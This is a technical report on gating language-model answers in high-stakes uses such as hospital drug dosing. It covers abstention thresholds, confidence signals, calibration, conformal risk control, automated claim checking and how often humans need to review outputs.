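A developer can also put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide when to withhold an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

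They propose instead telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when q is greater than t. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. Over ten answers, a model that is right nine times would gain nine points and lose nine, so it would score the same by abstaining.

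The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version published in Nature, uses 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the same rule on a different scale. With a target of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85.

The penalty plays the same role as L / W in a gate that only releases or withholds. For the hospital, L / W is 50, which gives a target of 50/51, or 98%. Kalai and colleagues wrote that penalties would ideally reflect real harm but called this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The designer of a gate has an easier task because the application and the group of users are known.

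Models have so far followed stated thresholds poorly. In the Nature version, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each asked 4,326 factual questions. They abstained more often as the target rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found almost no change in how often models abstained.

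*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B only partly followed the confidence threshold it was instructed to use. The model abstained more as the threshold rose, but a one-point increase in its confidence offset only about two-thirds of a one-point increase in the threshold.

A model can also abstain often without following the threshold. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 75%. But with that line included, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

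More capable models aren't necessarily better at deciding when to answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which lacked a definite answer or rested on a false premise. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, against 80% for GPT-5, and scored slightly lower than GPT-5 when errors were weighted by their consequences. Telling four of the models to consider the risk before answering did not reliably help them.

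Training may improve compliance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to follow a range of stated targets and reports competitive calibration. But when Moon trained a small model on stated thresholds, the model didn't respond consistently to thresholds it hadn't been trained on.

A gate avoids this problem because separate software can compare the model's confidence with the threshold. When Wang and colleagues did this on a set of very hard questions, all ten models scored higher under large penalties. GPT-5-mini's average score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high and needed correcting before the threshold could work properly.

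### A threshold for IT support tickets

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested an external threshold on 47,837 IT support requests. Software had to assign each ticket to one of eight categories or leave it to a person. Gupta set the cost of a correct assignment at 0, a person's review at 1 and a wrong assignment at 5. With these illustrative costs, the software should assign a ticket only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right, because a 20% chance of error has an expected cost of 1, the same as a review.

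A simple statistical classifier that assigned every ticket got 15.3% wrong, at an average cost of 0.763 per ticket. Gupta then chose a threshold using one set of tickets and tested it on another. With the threshold, the classifier assigned 70.5% of the tickets and left the rest to people. Wrong assignments fell to 3.5% of all tickets, and the average cost fell by 38.1%, to 0.472.

The calculated break-even point is 80% accuracy, but the chosen threshold was a score of 0.60 because the classifier was more accurate than its scores indicated. Gupta's results imply that it was right on about 73% of tickets scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and about 85% of those scored between 0.6 and 0.7, so its accuracy reaches 80% at a score of about 0.60. A threshold of 0.80 on the uncorrected scores would have reduced the cost by only 27.2%.

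Gupta also tested four small or older language models, each with and without examples in the prompt. Their confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini with examples was right on 45.9% of tickets but reported 100% confidence on every ticket. After Gupta corrected the scores to match actual accuracy, seven of the eight set-ups left every ticket to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, assigned 19 of 1,000 tickets, all correctly. These models had seen at most 24 examples, whereas the classifier had learned from more than 33,000 tickets, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are generally worse at the task.

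People reviewed the tickets at a known cost, and a wrong assignment mostly wasted time. Costs are much harder to set when an error could kill someone or put them in jail.

### Pricing lives and rights

Using the cost rule requires choosing L, which for many high-impact claims means assigning a number to a life or a right. In the hospital's figures, one wrong dose is equivalent to 500 checks. Many people would object that no amount of pharmacists' time can make up for a death. Replacing dollars with points doesn't answer this objection, because it applies to any exchange rate between time and lives.

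Rights raise a further problem because they belong to individuals. An expected cost offsets the harm to a person whom police detain after a false face match with the time that the system saves everyone else, even though the detained person gains nothing from that time. The organization that runs the gate also has a reason to set L too low, because it pays for the checks while other people suffer most of the harm from errors.

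Ranking harms avoids some of the difficulty. Lei and colleagues had language models look at four questions at a time and pick those where an error would have the most and least serious consequences. When 25 people did the same for 1,500 of the questions, their ranking correlated with the models' ranking at 0.71. But a ranking shows which errors are worse, not how much worse, so Lei and colleagues still had to choose how to convert the rankings into costs to calculate a threshold.

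An organization can instead set a fixed limit on the error rate. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a system that releases as many answers as possible without human help while keeping the error rate among them below that limit. It also shows that requiring a higher score for release doesn't always lower the error rate, so the organization has to measure the rate at each threshold. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) instead limits the chance of releasing anything on a task that the system can't solve.

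A ceiling is easier to explain to the public than a price, and auditors can test whether the organization keeps to it. But a ceiling on the average error rate can leave a few people with most of the risk. Suppose 9,000 released answers each have a 0.05% chance of being wrong, and 1,000 have a 0.5% chance. On average, 9.5 of the 10,000 will be wrong, which meets a ceiling of one in 1,000, but the patients who get the riskier answers face five times that limit. To protect individuals, the ceiling has to apply to each claim's chance of being wrong.

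A ceiling on each claim's chance of error still implies a value for L, the harm from an error. If the hospital checks every claim with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and each check costs 20 points and catches 80% of errors, the cost rule would justify that ceiling only if L were 25,000. A 1% ceiling in a second ward would imply an L of 2,500 for the same harm. A hundred checks on claims at 0.1% prevent 0.08 errors on average, while a hundred checks on the second ward's claims just below 1% would prevent almost 0.8. The hospital could therefore prevent more harm by moving some pharmacists' time to the second ward, but it might not notice this if it never calculated the implied values of L. Lei and colleagues prove a similar result for refusals, that a fixed budget for handling unnecessary ones is mathematically equivalent to a penalty on each.

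Absolute rules require a check no matter how unlikely an error is. Examples are ISMP's hard stop on daily methotrexate and the EU's rule that two people must verify a biometric match. Suppose the hospital checks all 2,000 weekly answers that its trigger covers, which takes 100 hours, and 0.1% of them are wrong. Pharmacists who catch 80% of errors would stop 1.6 wrong answers a week, or one for every 62.5 hours of checking. They would still miss about 21 a year, even though they check every answer.

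The hospital could eliminate those 21 errors only by withholding every answer, but that could also kill people, because a nurse who can't find out how fast to infuse a drug may treat the patient too late. Since either choice puts lives at risk, refusing to compare the risks doesn't protect anyone.

Absolute rules make the most sense when an error would be catastrophic and the check is quick, as with daily methotrexate. They also suit rights that an organization shouldn't be able to trade for efficiency, such as the right not to be detained because of a false match. For other claims, a ceiling on each claim is a reasonable compromise if the organization publishes how much staff time the ceiling implies spending to prevent one error. Patients can argue about whether preventing one wrong dose is worth 62.5 hours of a pharmacist's time, even though they may be unable to judge whether L should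 be 10,000 or 25,000.

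## Estimating the chance that a claim is wrong

Under the cost rule, the hospital releases a claim when p, the chance that the claim is wrong, is below 0.25%. Nobody can observe p directly, so the gate has to use a signal, such as the model's own confidence. The designer has to learn from past cases how often answers with a given signal are wrong.

A signal can rank answers well even if its numbers are badly off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometry before it tried them. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems. Still, it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores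 higher than a randomly chosen failure. The model's AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gate mostly needs good ranking, because labelled cases can be used to correct the estimates but not a bad ranking.

### Four signals

**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. For an answer of T tokens, a gate can use the average log-probability, (1/T) × Σ log P(token | the text before it). This takes almost no extra computation, but many companies don't reveal their commercial models' token probabilities. On medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found token probabilities more reliable than the models' stated confidence for every model tested, though only slightly for GPT-4o.

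Log-probability measures how strongly the model favored its wording, which can have little to do with the facts. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong answer with reasoning on. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that a related signal also reversed on questions about citations.

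A gate can ask the model to state its confidence in a claim. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated a Brier score for each, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about as well as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than this guesser, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models.

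In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. The gap also ranged from 4.1 to 14.1 points across specialties. Even the smallest gap is far too large for a hospital with a release threshold of 0.25%.

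A model's confidence can also stay high when a question has no good answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical questions with "insufficient information". Some of the five models they tested kept choosing wrong options with high confidence.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** The gate asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers match. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary.

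**Semantic entropy** refines agreement by grouping answers that mean the same thing in different words. The entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the hospital's assistant answers a methotrexate question ten times, and seven answers give a weekly dose, two a daily dose and one a twice-weekly dose. Using natural logarithms, H is 0.80. Dividing by log 10, the entropy if all ten answers had different meanings, gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

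In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested a simplified version of this method on school math problems, where it identified a small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. It also did well on artificial arithmetic problems, but counting the digits and operations in the question worked just as well. A designer should therefore compare any signal with a simple estimate of how hard the question is. Repeated answers also take a lot of computation. At ten per question, the hospital would have to generate 100,000 answers a week.

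Neither form of agreement detects an error that the model makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model repeated about 12% of its fabricated answers identically in all ten attempts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions.

A model that has learned the wrong dose may repeat it every time it is asked, so checking whether its answers agree can miss the error. Reasoning makes this problem worse. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of math problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes overall, but comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the mistakes they do make.

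### Correcting the numbers

Labelled cases can bring a signal closer to a real probability. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small model to read reports of clinical trials and classify each result as an increase, a decrease or no significant difference. Li used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident. Li chose 1.34 using 654 separate questions. On the test questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.7 to 1.7 points.

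The model got 7.3% of the test questions wrong. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, it got 2.6% wrong. Skipping those answers could save a reviewer much of the reading, but their error rate is still about ten times the hospital's limit.

Some developers now build models specifically to assign a probability to each option in a fixed list. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report an average gap of 2.0 points for their company's model on a hidden test run by others. A gate could use such a model to rate a claim as sound or wrong, but the hospital would still need to measure the error rate on its own questions.

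### From a score to a release rule

Suppose each answer has an uncertainty score U, and the gate releases the answer if U is no higher than a cut-off t. Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage, the share of answers released: φ(t) = P(U ≤ t)
- Selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong: R(t) = P(wrong | U ≤ t)

If n of N labelled cases fall at or below the cut-off and k of those n are wrong, the estimated share of cases at or below the cut-off is n/N and their estimated error rate is k/n. Because k/n can be low by chance, the designer also needs an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors in n cases is 5%. At any higher error rate, that chance is smaller.

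Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Set the target error rate and a list of cut-offs before looking at the results.
2. Have experts label a sample of past answers as sound or wrong.
3. Calculate the upper bound on the error rate at each cut-off.
4. Choose the highest cut-off whose bound meets the target. If none does, the gate can't release answers on this signal alone.

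Trying several cut-offs gives luck several chances, so the procedure divides the permitted 5% among them. With five cut-offs, each bound must hold with 99% confidence. Suppose the hospital labels 5,000 answers, finds 100 wrong, and wants at most 0.25% of released answers to be wrong:

| Cut-off | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.23% |
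| 0.05 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.22% |
| 0.10 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.10% | 0.29% |
| 0.20 | 4,500 | 15 | 0.33% | 0.59% |
| No limit | 5,000 | 100 | 2.00% | 2.5% |

The hospital should choose a cut-off of 0.05, which gives a coverage of 60%. A cut-off of 0.10 would release 1,000 more answers at an observed error rate well below the target, but the data can't rule out a true error rate of 0.29%.

This procedure limits the average error rate among released answers, but the cost rule applies to each claim. The riskiest released answers are those just below the cut-off. Of the 1,000 answers between 0.02 and 0.05, one was wrong, so their true error rate could be as high as 0.47% at 95% confidence. The hospital would need more labelled cases from that band to apply the cost rule strictly.

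Some error targets require a gate to withhold most answers, however good its signal is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a share μ of answers is wrong and the target is α, the gate must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all answers. For the hospital, with μ at 2% and α at 0.25%, the minimum is only 1.8%. But on one set of factual questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would mean withholding at least 78% of the answers. A designer can do this calculation before choosing a signal.

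### How many labelled cases?

The simplest case is a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

A test of 250 answers with no mistakes is still consistent with an error rate of one in 84. To support an error-rate ceiling of 0.25%, the hospital needs about 1,200 error-free cases at a cut-off it has already chosen. If it finds one error, it needs about 1,900 cases in total.

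All of these must be answers the gate would release. At 60% coverage, finding 1,200 of them means labelling about 2,000 answers, or 100 hours of work at three minutes each. A good gate could still fail the test, because with a true error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,200 would be free of errors only 30% of the time. The hospital should therefore plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors.

### Conformal prediction

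Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time.

Suppose the hospital has 99 labelled cases. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its limit, q. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than q. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the label in the set. In general, q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of n scores, where α is the permitted share of misses. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the sets are then larger.

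A gate can use two labels, "sound" and "wrong". It releases a claim if the set contains only "sound", and holds it if the set contains "wrong" or is empty.

Statisticians call the share of sets that contain the truth "coverage". This report calls it "set coverage" to distinguish it from the share of answers a gate releases. A set coverage of 90% doesn't guarantee that 90% of released answers are right. If a gate releases half of all cases, including all of the 10% whose sets miss the truth, one in five released answers is wrong.

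Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other average losses, as long as the loss has a maximum and never rises as the rule becomes stricter. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes both methods from direct control of the error rate among accepted answers. A gate usually needs this direct control, which Dong and Shinnou's upper bounds provide.

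### When the average hides the errors

An overall guarantee can also fail in the cases the hospital built the gate to catch. If a system labels every answer "sound" and 2% of the answers are wrong, its set coverage is 98%, which meets a 90% target even though the system releases every wrong answer.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured how often prediction sets contain the true label for rare cases. They made 3,150 runs on 15 tabular datasets, on subjects such as fraud, disease and equipment failure, using conventional classifiers rather than language models. With a 90% target and a single threshold for all cases, the sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of rare cases on average. For truck failures, which made up 1.7% of one dataset, the figure was below 1%.

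The remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each class, using only labelled cases from that class. This raised set coverage for the rare class by 61.7 percentage points, to 92.2%. With a 90% target for the "wrong" class, the hospital's gate would release at most about 20 of every 200 wrong claims. But the hospital would first need enough wrong claims to set the limit. Singh and colleagues recommend other methods when there are fewer than 50 rare cases. If 2% of answers are wrong, pharmacists would have to label about 2,500 to find 50 wrong ones.

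The extra protection also creates more work. The share of cases that the system couldn't decide rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. Singh and colleagues calculate the highest price per review at which this is worthwhile:

break-even review cost = (cost of errors without review − cost of errors with review) / share of cases reviewed

Both error costs are averages per case. With the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1, raising the cost of missing a rare case from 5 to 50 raised the break-even value from 0.82 to 4.35. The savings disappeared if reviewers got 18% or more of their cases wrong. The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper gives the average cost of the same no-review method as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another. A designer should use the formula with local costs.

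### Separate thresholds for groups

The gate acts before anyone knows whether a claim is wrong, but the ward, the type of drug and the patient's age are usually known by then. The gate can therefore use different cut-offs for different wards, types of drug and age groups.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) reports that 2.3% of the facts GPT-4.1 extracted from 1,000 US drug labels were wrong. With a 5% limit on the error rate and one cut-off for all sections, the system could accept every fact, even though about 26% of those in the sections on use in children were wrong. With a separate cut-off for each section, it accepted every fact about adverse reactions, rejected 60% of those about drug interactions, and rejected all those about use in children because no cut-off met the limit. Shrestha and Kim used observed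 error rates instead of upper bounds, so the results for smaller sections have weaker support than those for larger ones.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes a way to combine narrow and broad groups. The system first tries the cut-off for the narrowest group a question belongs to, such as hard questions in one subject. If that group has no valid cut-off, or the answer fails it, the system tries the next broader group. When the mix of questions changed, a single overall cut-off exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. For two models on one set of science questions, the group method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, though by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The share of questions the models answered also fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, the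 models either answered nothing or still exceeded the limit for some groups.

The hospital can't make its groups so narrow that each patient gets an individual guarantee, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes is generally impossible with a finite sample. Even with ten groups, it would need about 2,100 error-free cases in each, or 21,000 in total, to support a 0.25% ceiling in all ten at once with 95% confidence. It would do better to choose a few groups where errors are most dangerous or most common, such as doses for children, and send a pharmacist every answer from any group that lacks enough labelled cases.

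### What breaks the guarantees

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. If the hospital opens its assistant to patients, they will probably ask vaguer questions than nurses do, and the old cut-off may no longer be safe. Kotte took cut-offs set on one dataset and applied them to another, where the models' overall error rate exceeded the target. The error rate among released answers also exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in didn't fix this, although it worked well when the data changed gradually.

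Changing the model has a similar effect. Dong and Shinnou's proof applies to one fixed model with fixed settings, and Althoubi found that just switching on reasoning can reverse a signal. After an update to the model or its instructions, the hospital should label a new sample before relying on the old cut-off. It should also watch for slower drift.

Finally, the labels may be wrong. If pharmacists overlook one wrong answer in five when they label the sample, 1,200 apparently error-free cases give an upper bound of 0.31%, not 0.25%. Pharmacists can also make a good gate look bad by marking sound answers as errors. If they do this to 0.5% of sound answers, they will report about six errors in 1,200 cases even if the assistant made none, and the upper bound will be about 1%.

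A larger sample corrects neither problem. Using AI to label the cases, as Shrestha and Kim did for the drug labels, makes large samples practical. But if the AI judge makes the same errors as the assistant, it will mark wrong doses as sound. The hospital should therefore have a second pharmacist independently label part of the sample, including answers that the first labeller marked as sound.

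## Checking a claim by machine

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, but it doesn't show which claim is wrong. To find that out, software has to compare each claim with evidence. Most systems split the answer into claims, pick those worth checking, retrieve evidence, compare it with each claim, decide what to do, and repair or remove the claims that fail. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict.

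### Splitting answers and finding claims

Suppose the hospital's assistant writes, "If her kidneys work normally, she can start on 10 mg of methotrexate once a week and take folic acid on another day." If the software checks this sentence as a single claim, it may find support only for the folic acid and still pass the whole sentence, including the dose. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model repeatedly made this error with compound claims. But if the software splits the sentence too finely, "she can start on 10 mg a week" loses the condition about her kidneys. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also describes this risk.

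Language models usually split text into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted. Only one misstated the original, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Matching each part of a claim with the right evidence is harder than splitting the claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting helped only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, which people had selected by hand. Repeating all the evidence beside every part didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. When the software was unsure about a part, leaving it unverified did less damage to the overall verdict than guessing wrong.

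The software also has to recognize which statements need checking. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara et al., 2026) describes a system that listens to conversations and checks what people say about traffic law. Its first claim detector was trained to ignore only the small talk of traffic stops, and it flagged 77% of the short stretches of speech in an unrelated lab meeting. Adding everyday conversation to the training examples, and testing whether any rule was relevant, reduced the figure to 8.7%.

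The final detector still caught 112 of 117 test claims. Four of the five it missed were about police powers, which few of its training examples covered. It also flagged only 57% of claims about allergies, a new subject. A hospital that extends its gate from drug doses to another subject, such as blood transfusions, should therefore test the detector again.

### Comparing claims with official rules

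CLAIMGATE searches 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas law and 22 summaries of court rulings, and retrieves the five most relevant rules. A language model with 7 billion parameters then restates the claim as a plain rule and picks one of the five or none; it can't cite any other rule. It quotes the chosen rule's deciding words and marks the restated claim and the rule as the same, different or unrelated. Ordinary code converts that mark into a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered".

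Forcha and colleagues tested the system on 141 claims that they hadn't used to develop it. They counted an error as serious if the system labeled a true claim false or a false claim true.

| Set-up | Correct verdicts | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.1% | 5 |
| Same model without retrieved rules | 59.6% | 20 |
| Model gives the verdict directly | 78.7% | 13 |
| Ten retrieved rules instead of five | 85.1% | 10 |
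| Larger model, with 14 billion parameters | 83.0% | 13 |

When the model gave its verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors, and in ten of them it called a true claim false. Most of those ten claims contained words such as "can't" or "only". Restating the claims first made them easier to compare with the rule.

The larger model was more accurate overall, but it made a larger number of serious errors because it gave a definite verdict more often. The full system gave 28 incorrect verdicts, and 23 were "not covered" for claims that the law did settle. A gate can send those to a person, so they do far less harm than a false claim marked "supported". A designer who compared only accuracy would choose the larger model, which is probably worse for a gate. The evidence against it is not conclusive, because the difference of eight serious errors could be due to chance and the researchers had written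 the instructions for the smaller model.

Forcha and colleagues also wrote the claims themselves, because they had no labelled recordings of real traffic stops. Real speech would probably be harder to check. In live tests, the speech recognition produced phrases such as "drink white driving". With only 141 claims, the 95% interval for the full system's serious errors runs from one to nine.

The benefit of retrieval did carry over to medicine. On 148 allergy claims, also written by the researchers, the system again made 5 serious errors with retrieval, compared with 20 without it. Most of those 20 errors were on true claims based on recent guidance, such as a 2023 change to the advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies.

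Some of the remaining errors would be easy to catch. The system marked "the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30" as supported while quoting a rule that sets the limit at 15 miles per hour. A few lines of code comparing the two numbers would have found the mistake.

### Repairing and removing claims

*VERITYGATE* uses only ordinary code to compare claims with evidence. In its test, a program chose credit cards for a customer and a language model explained the choice. The model also had to list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and the code ran four checks on those lists. The table gives the lowest and highest number of errors among three models, which each wrote 150 explanations.

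| Check | Requirement | Errors before repair | Errors after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every cited record exists | 1–6 | 0–4 |
| Names | Every cited card or category is on an approved list | 0–47 | 0–43 |
| Numbers | Every cited number exactly matches one in the evidence | 0–388 | 1–97 |
| Claim type | The claim cites the kind of evidence that its type requires | 885–985 | 652–841 |

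To repair failed claims, the software returns them to the model once, with the reason for each failure. It keeps whichever version has fewer failures and removes any claims that still fail. The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but did not clearly change for Llama 3.3. A second repair of Sonnet's claims brought no clear gain.

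A higher pass rate doesn't mean the user gets more verified information. After repair, the average number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67 for Sonnet and from 4.29 to 3.58 for Llama, because the models dropped claims instead of correcting them. About a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no passing claims left.

Many of the rejected claims may have been true. All 841 of Sonnet's failures after repair broke the claim-type rule, and a true claim can break that rule by citing the wrong kind of record. The number check also rejected "2400.0" when the evidence contained "2400.00".

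False claims can pass too, because the code checks the model's lists and not the text that the user reads. If the model leaves the lists empty, the code has nothing to reject. The rules also don't check that a number belongs to the right name, so a claim that gave one card's fee as another's could pass. In a hospital, the same flaw could let through one drug's dose under another drug's name. The hospital should have separate software extract the drug, dose and frequency from the text and compare all three with a single row of the dosing table.

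### Accept, reject or send to the strong check

Many weak checks produce a score instead of a verdict. Kiyani and colleagues set two thresholds for this score. They accept answers above the upper one, reject those below the lower one, and send the rest to the strong check.

They show that this design is optimal under two assumptions. The strong check is always right, and the weak score w is a calibrated probability that the answer is sound. They count each strong check as a cost of 1 and look for the rule that minimizes

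share of answers sent to the strong check + λ₁ × share of wrong answers accepted + λ₂ × share of sound answers rejected

where λ₁ and λ₂ are penalties that the operator chooses. If α₀ is the overall share of wrong answers and α₁ the share of sound ones, the expected cost of each action for an answer with score w is:

- Strong check: 1
- Accept: λ₁(1 − w) / α₀
- Reject: λ₂w / α₁

As the score rises, the expected loss from accepting falls and the expected loss from rejecting rises, while the loss from running a strong check stays the same. Therefore, no rule based only on the score has a lower expected loss than rejecting below α₁/λ₂, accepting above 1 − α₀/λ₁, and running the strong check in between.

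If 2% of answers are wrong, the hospital's costs from earlier give λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 9.8. The gate would accept answers that score above 0.998 and reject those below 0.1. The reject threshold is so low because the design assumes a perfect pharmacist, who can safely check even very doubtful answers. For a pharmacist who misses one wrong dose in five, that threshold rises to about 0.92, based on the earlier calculation.

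#### How the thresholds move

Real scores are often poorly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also provide an algorithm that needs neither calibration nor a stable mix of questions. The operator sets a target α, the largest acceptable share of wrong answers that the gate accepts. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm moves the upper threshold:

- up by η(1 − α)/q if the answer scored above it
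- down by ηα/q if it did not

Here η is the step size and q is the probability that an answer in that zone gets a strong check. With a target of 10%, the upward step is nine times the downward step for the same q, so the threshold tends to settle where one wrong answer in ten scores above it. Sound answers move the lower threshold by a similar rule.

The algorithm also sends a small random sample of the accepted and rejected answers to the strong check. Without that sample, errors among the accepted answers would go undetected. If new kinds of questions made the scores too high, the gate could accept almost everything, and there would be no evidence to correct it. When the algorithm samples one accepted answer in ten, each error it finds represents about ten, so it divides the step by q. If the hospital released 8,840 answers a week, checking a one-in-ten sample would take a pharmacist about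 44 hours.

The algorithm keeps the error rate at or below the target plus a margin. The margin shrinks as more wrong answers pass through the system, so it shrinks slowly when errors are rare. For a hospital with 200 wrong answers a week, a one-in-ten sample and a step size of 0.01, the formula still gives a margin of about 10 percentage points after a year, at 95% confidence. With a 10% target, the algorithm would therefore guarantee only that the error rate stays below about 20%. Actual error rates can be much closer to the target, as they were in the researchers' tests on math problems and Sudoku.

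The algorithm also reduced the number of strong checks in those tests. Using the strong check at every step solved 44.2% of the Sudoku puzzles with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, while the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87. On the hardest math problems, where the weak scores were less informative, the algorithm avoided fewer checks and lost more accuracy. It solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when every step was strongly checked.

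#### Choosing among several weak checks

A weak check that works well on easy questions may fail on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a pool of weak checks, each with its own pair of thresholds. For each answer, the algorithm picks one check at random, favoring those that have agreed with the strong check at low cost. It then combines that check's score with a measure of how many other answers to the same question agree.

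The test used two small language models as the weak checks, with a target of accepting at most 20% of wrong answers. The algorithm accepted between 14% and 20% on four sets of questions. Each model used alone with the original method missed the target on all four sets, accepting between 26% and 84%. The original guarantee allows a large margin on short runs, so these results don't contradict it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing between models and how much from the added measure of agreement.

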